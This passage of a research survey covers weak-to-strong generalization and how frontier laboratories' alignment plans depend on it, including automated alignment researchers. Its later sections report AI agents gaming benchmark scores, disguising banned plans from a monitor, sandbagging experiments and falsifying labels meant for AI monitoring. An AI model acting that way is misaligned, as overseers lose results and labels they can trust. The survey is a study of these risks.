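Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong. It prompts the untrained strong model for its preference, using several prompts and both answer orders, then combines that preference with the weak label using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label favours B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on items like this, A's chance is still 61%, so the method favours A despite the label. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 21%, so the method favours B. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the supervisor's errors, for two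 more rounds.

The other three methods mainly choose or adjust weak labels. One keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representations (0.75). Another trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first and then on all of them (0.68), so it doesn't permanently discard the harder items. The third softens the labels that the strong model learns least from (0.62).

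These results show that mixing methods can work well on one data set, but not how much the mixing contributed. Wen and colleagues say the agents usually tested the parts of their methods and removed most of those that didn't help, but don't publish scores for the parts alone. The agents also had far more working time than the human researchers, and chose their methods using scores on the test data. A useful follow-up would rerun the 0.93 method with and without the probe's weights, and with and without step 4, using the same number of seeds.

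### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing only the hyperparameters to change. The best method worked on both, with a PGR of 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline there. The other helped on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

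The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 failed for a similar reason. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account says it used the method that combines probabilities with Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. The best configuration improved accuracy on chat preferences by 0.5 points, within the noise. The production model's untrained preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the strong model had given A a 50% chance, the combined probability would always have favoured the weak label.

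This trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would transfer. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out the model's preferences, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first. The result is still useful because it identifies a condition that a developer can easily check before training, namely whether the strong model's own predictions on the new task are better than guessing.

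### How to judge a claimed combination

A combination should be tested on harder data and in a second domain. Some agents gamed the scoring by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. On mathematics and coding, agents found ways to score well without using either the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge, so the researchers excluded those tasks from the search. Some of these tricks also worked on the second test sets. Harder problems from a similar source can therefore reveal a method that fails when difficulty rises, but they may miss one that relies on a quirk the two sets share. A test in a different domain is more likely to catch it.

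*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives evidence for using several data sets during the search as well. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce known problems such as deception and flattery. Methods that improved three to five benchmarks at once also improved a hidden one, while optimizing a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalized.

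**Limiting what the scores can influence.** Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions prevented gaming only when the cap was extreme, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under practical caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Even without gaming, choosing the best of many methods inflates its score. If 150 equally good methods have scores with a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.6 points better than it is. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, that adds 0.26 to PGR.

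Chen and colleagues used a better safeguard than a cap. The researchers chose among the leading methods with a benchmark hidden from their agents, then tested the chosen method with an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. Human researchers need the same separation between selection and testing, as the choice of checkpoints in the MATH experiments by Sun and colleagues shows.

**A combination should be tested at the scale where it will be used.** Chen and colleagues gave every method the same training budget, about 30 minutes on one GPU, then repeated the best ones on models up to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held. That is reassuring for modest increases in size, but the gap between a 4-billion-parameter model and a production system is probably much wider. They also ran one search directly on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which avoids transferring a method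 from a smaller model but takes more compute per attempt. A production trial of a combination should also test at least the better of the two methods on its own at full budget, because a comparison with only plain training can't justify adding the second method.

All of these tests need correct labels for the hard problems, so developers have to run them on stand-in tasks. Canavan and colleagues warn that on real tasks beyond human ability, an elicitation method can fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are severe. A stand-in is more informative if it includes the difficulties a developer expects in practice, such as rare failures or questions without an answer, even if that makes every method look worse.

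## What frontier laboratories' alignment plans rely on

Laboratories publish research agendas, arguments about risk and rules for training runs, but they disclose little about how they supervise their strongest models. Few of these documents mention easy-to-hard or weak-to-strong generalization, though a plan can depend on either without naming it. If a developer tests an AI grader on tasks that experts can check and then has it score work that nobody can check, the developer is assuming that the grader stays accurate as tasks get harder. A developer makes a similar assumption when it tests a monitor only on known kinds of misbehaviour and relies on it to catch new ones.

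### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, a model about as good at alignment research as people are, and then use large amounts of compute to have it align more capable models. Scalable oversight would provide a training signal on tasks that people struggle to judge, and the plan explicitly relied on generalization to extend that signal to tasks people can't supervise. The team would check the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and would train some models to be misaligned to see whether its methods detected them. All of this research was still to be done, on models that did not yet exist.

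Leike gave rough numbers for the goal that December in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. The team's techniques had to work on models with up to four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model. He estimated that superintelligence was more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level, and the automated researcher was supposed to help close the rest of that gap.

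Leike thought plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude, and that evaluation should cover at least one or two more because it is easier than generation. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two. He called the total a rough educated guess with large error bars.

Only the figure for evaluation comes from a direct measurement. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the gap between how well workers could write answers and how well they could judge them was equivalent to two or three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Leike used a lower figure, but the measurement came from generalist workers and ordinary requests from InstructGPT's users. Applying it to alignment research extrapolates from easy tasks to hard ones, and Leike acknowledged that evaluation isn't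 easier than generation on some tasks.

The figure for weak-to-strong training seems cautious because Burns and colleagues tested much wider gaps, but their student models recovered only part of the lost performance. Leike didn't specify how much a student must recover for a method to count as covering an order of magnitude. The figure for scalable oversight is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it is a requirement and not an estimate of what scalable oversight can achieve.

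The sum is also correct only if the gains don't overlap. A critic helps people by making an answer easier to judge, so some of its gain may already be counted in the advantage that evaluation has over generation.

Leike's main worry about the total was that models' skills are uneven. GPT-4 would beat anyone at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at many, and could be more than four orders of magnitude beyond human level.

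Leike suggested that developers who don't want to take generalization on faith could still use weak-to-strong training to reduce the number of labels that scalable oversight needs. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind's roadmap and a safety case for debate

Google DeepMind's approach to technical AGI safety and security, published in April 2025, covers future AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its plan to prevent misalignment starts with amplified oversight, the company's term for scalable oversight, which includes debate. It then uses robust training to make the model behave well in situations unlike those it trained on. Monitoring and access controls are a second line of defence in case the model is misaligned anyway.

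Google DeepMind's plan depends less on transfer than OpenAI's 2023 plan did, because amplified oversight aims to judge hard tasks directly. But robust training still has to produce good behaviour in situations that no overseer has judged. Google DeepMind calls the plan a roadmap, not a solution. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues is a public test of one part of it, on mathematics problems with known answers.

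Frontier laboratories increasingly plan to produce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have long used them. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three arguments that could form part of a safety case for models capable of sabotage. It said a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally give an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe.

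Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate in 2025. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and argues that:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during deployment.
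4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the agent during deployment, so the agent's honesty doesn't have to generalize to new tasks without further training. The second claim is more likely to rest on an unstated easy-to-hard assumption. Researchers can measure whether successful debaters are honest on questions with known answers, but the agent will also work on questions without them. Kenton and colleagues needed the correct answers to see that accuracy collapsed when their critic learned to win with long critiques. The sketch is a hypothetical argument, and Buhl and colleagues identify research problems that would have to be solved before it could be convincing.

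### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's recent documents focus more on containing and monitoring models than on supervising them. One of these, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because it expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

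A Chinese press report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), says the documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was already applying the guidelines at the time. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*.

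Neither article mentions debate or weak-to-strong training. The supervision they describe is mostly grading. Agents and people look for faulty training environments, and developers tune graders to penalize models that exploit the tests. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. This rule limits some of the methods in the MATH experiments, because a process reward model that scored each step of private reasoning would break it.

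These safeguards depend on transfer from known exploits to new ones. Developers tune graders on the exploits they have found, and the guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known types of misbehaviour. A policy working on harder tasks may find exploits that neither the graders nor the monitors were designed to catch.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar, earlier problem with long tasks. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running work failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the kinds of tasks a model will do in deployment and how long they take. It built new evaluations from the failures, and improving on them made the model safer in later use. This approach resembles collecting expert labels on hard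 problems, but it works only for failures that somebody notices.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that adding a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health scenarios alone also improved results on tests outside health. This transfer between fields is encouraging for Ansh's proposal to train in fields where people can check the answers, although the researchers could measure the gains only on benchmarks they knew how to score.

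OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company said it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring then and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important as models gain broader access in deployment. Much of the evidence from training therefore has to carry over from a closed environment to an open one.

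Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers limit how far AI surpasses people. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can monitor models reliably. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about agreeing on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

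The proposal does not specify a supervision method. Its main measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Leike's concern about uneven skills applies here, because two models with the same perplexity could differ in how well they do research or deceive a monitor.

### Anthropic's research and what it uses in training

Anthropic's January 2025 recommendations for technical AI safety research list easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization under scalable oversight, alongside recursive oversight and honesty. Anthropic has since published the large search for weak-to-strong methods and the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues.

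Less is public about what Anthropic uses to train its released models, but it is known to use a constitution, a written statement of values that guides training. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model judges answers against written principles, replacing much of the human feedback on harmlessness. This assumes the model applies the principles correctly in cases no person has checked.

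Anthropic has also tried two methods discussed earlier on production models: the reward model trained without human labels and a weak-to-strong method from its automated search. The published results do not show whether either method helps train released models.

Anthropic also plans for the possibility that training fails. An April 2025 post argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. In October 2025, the company's first sabotage risk report concluded that, as of that summer, the risk from its deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. In January 2026, it reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage Anthropic. Using that result as evidence about a model that hides its aims would again mean generalizing from an easy case to a hard one.

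### Giving alignment research to AI

Automated alignment research has outlived the Superalignment team. Leike's case for it rests on evaluation being easier than generation. He doubted that he would have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but recognized its value once Collin Burns proposed it. A model trained on researchers' judgements could look for other ideas of this kind, and he described several ways it could help:

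- It could read far more than people can and find ideas they would recognize as good. This mostly requires the model to copy their judgement.
- Automated engineering could make experiments cheap enough to test ideas that researchers aren't confident in. This requires experiments with results people can trust.
- It could pursue ideas that researchers would wrongly dismiss. Leike expected this to require both weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight, since the model has to judge better than the people who trained it.

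Only the last of these depends on the model exceeding its supervisors' judgement, but an automated researcher would also add the most there. A model might also do poor work deliberately. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models could underperform on machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing. In 2026, it described frontier models sabotaging code and falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring. If automated researchers produce the labels for the next model, any false labels would become part of that model's supervision.

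In an August 2026 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested automated research on ten known failures that are easy to evaluate because public benchmarks can measure them. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and shared their scores and code.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures where people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long costs roughly $130 at about $4 per agent-hour, excluding GPUs, while each human researcher cost $150 per hour. Starting agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

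The comparison favours the agents because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. That check reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although each drop was within the margin of error.

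The agents also tried to cheat, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods. Most of these involved rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and some copied the benchmarks' format or disguised a banned plan. None became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Their search on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to how a laboratory might use automated research. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, created the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the checkpoint's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. In Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios and an AI judge rates the target model's behaviour.

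This result is weaker than it looks, because Sonnet 5 optimized the Petri score directly instead of holding it out for the final test. The two models also scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), so the experiment doesn't test supervision across a large capability gap.

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. New or rare failures have no benchmark to improve on, and some may appear only after days of work, which would slow the feedback the agents depend on. The study therefore supports using automated researchers on problems people can already measure. To use them to invent an oversight method, people would need a way to judge the method on tasks without known answers.

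OpenAI is publicly cautious about removing people from this process. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Methods, in order | Models covered | Status | Reliance on easy-to-hard transfer | Not disclosed |
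|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment plan, 2023 | Scalable oversight; generalization; automated checks; tests with misaligned models | A human-level automated researcher, then stronger models | Research goal; team dissolved in 2024 | Open | How much of the performance gap a method must recover |
| Google DeepMind's roadmap, 2025 | Amplified oversight; robust training; monitoring and access controls | Future models that match highly skilled people | Roadmap | Partly open, through robust training | How much of the roadmap Gemini's training follows |
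| Debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | Debate training; continued training during deployment | A research agent inside an AI company | Hypothetical | Assumed in the link between debating well and honesty | Nothing withheld; the evidence doesn't exist yet |
| Anthropic's published work, 2022–2026 | Training guided by a constitution; audits before release; weak-to-strong and elicitation methods | Claude models | First two in use, the rest experimental | Assumed in AI feedback and audits; tested openly in research | Whether the experimental methods help train released models |
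| Automated researchers, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Agents propose training methods; benchmarks score them; AI audits test the best | Open models and an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint | Experiment | Mostly avoided by choosing measurable failures | Whether Anthropic uses the methods in production |
| OpenAI's training safeguards, 2026 | Data checks and grader tuning; containment; monitoring | Frontier models in training | In use, still developing | Assumed in graders and monitors | How accurate graders are on tasks people can't check |
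| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, 2026 | Capability thresholds; evidence that developers can monitor the model | Models approaching superintelligence | Proposal | Reduced by limiting the gap between models and people | Where the thresholds would be |
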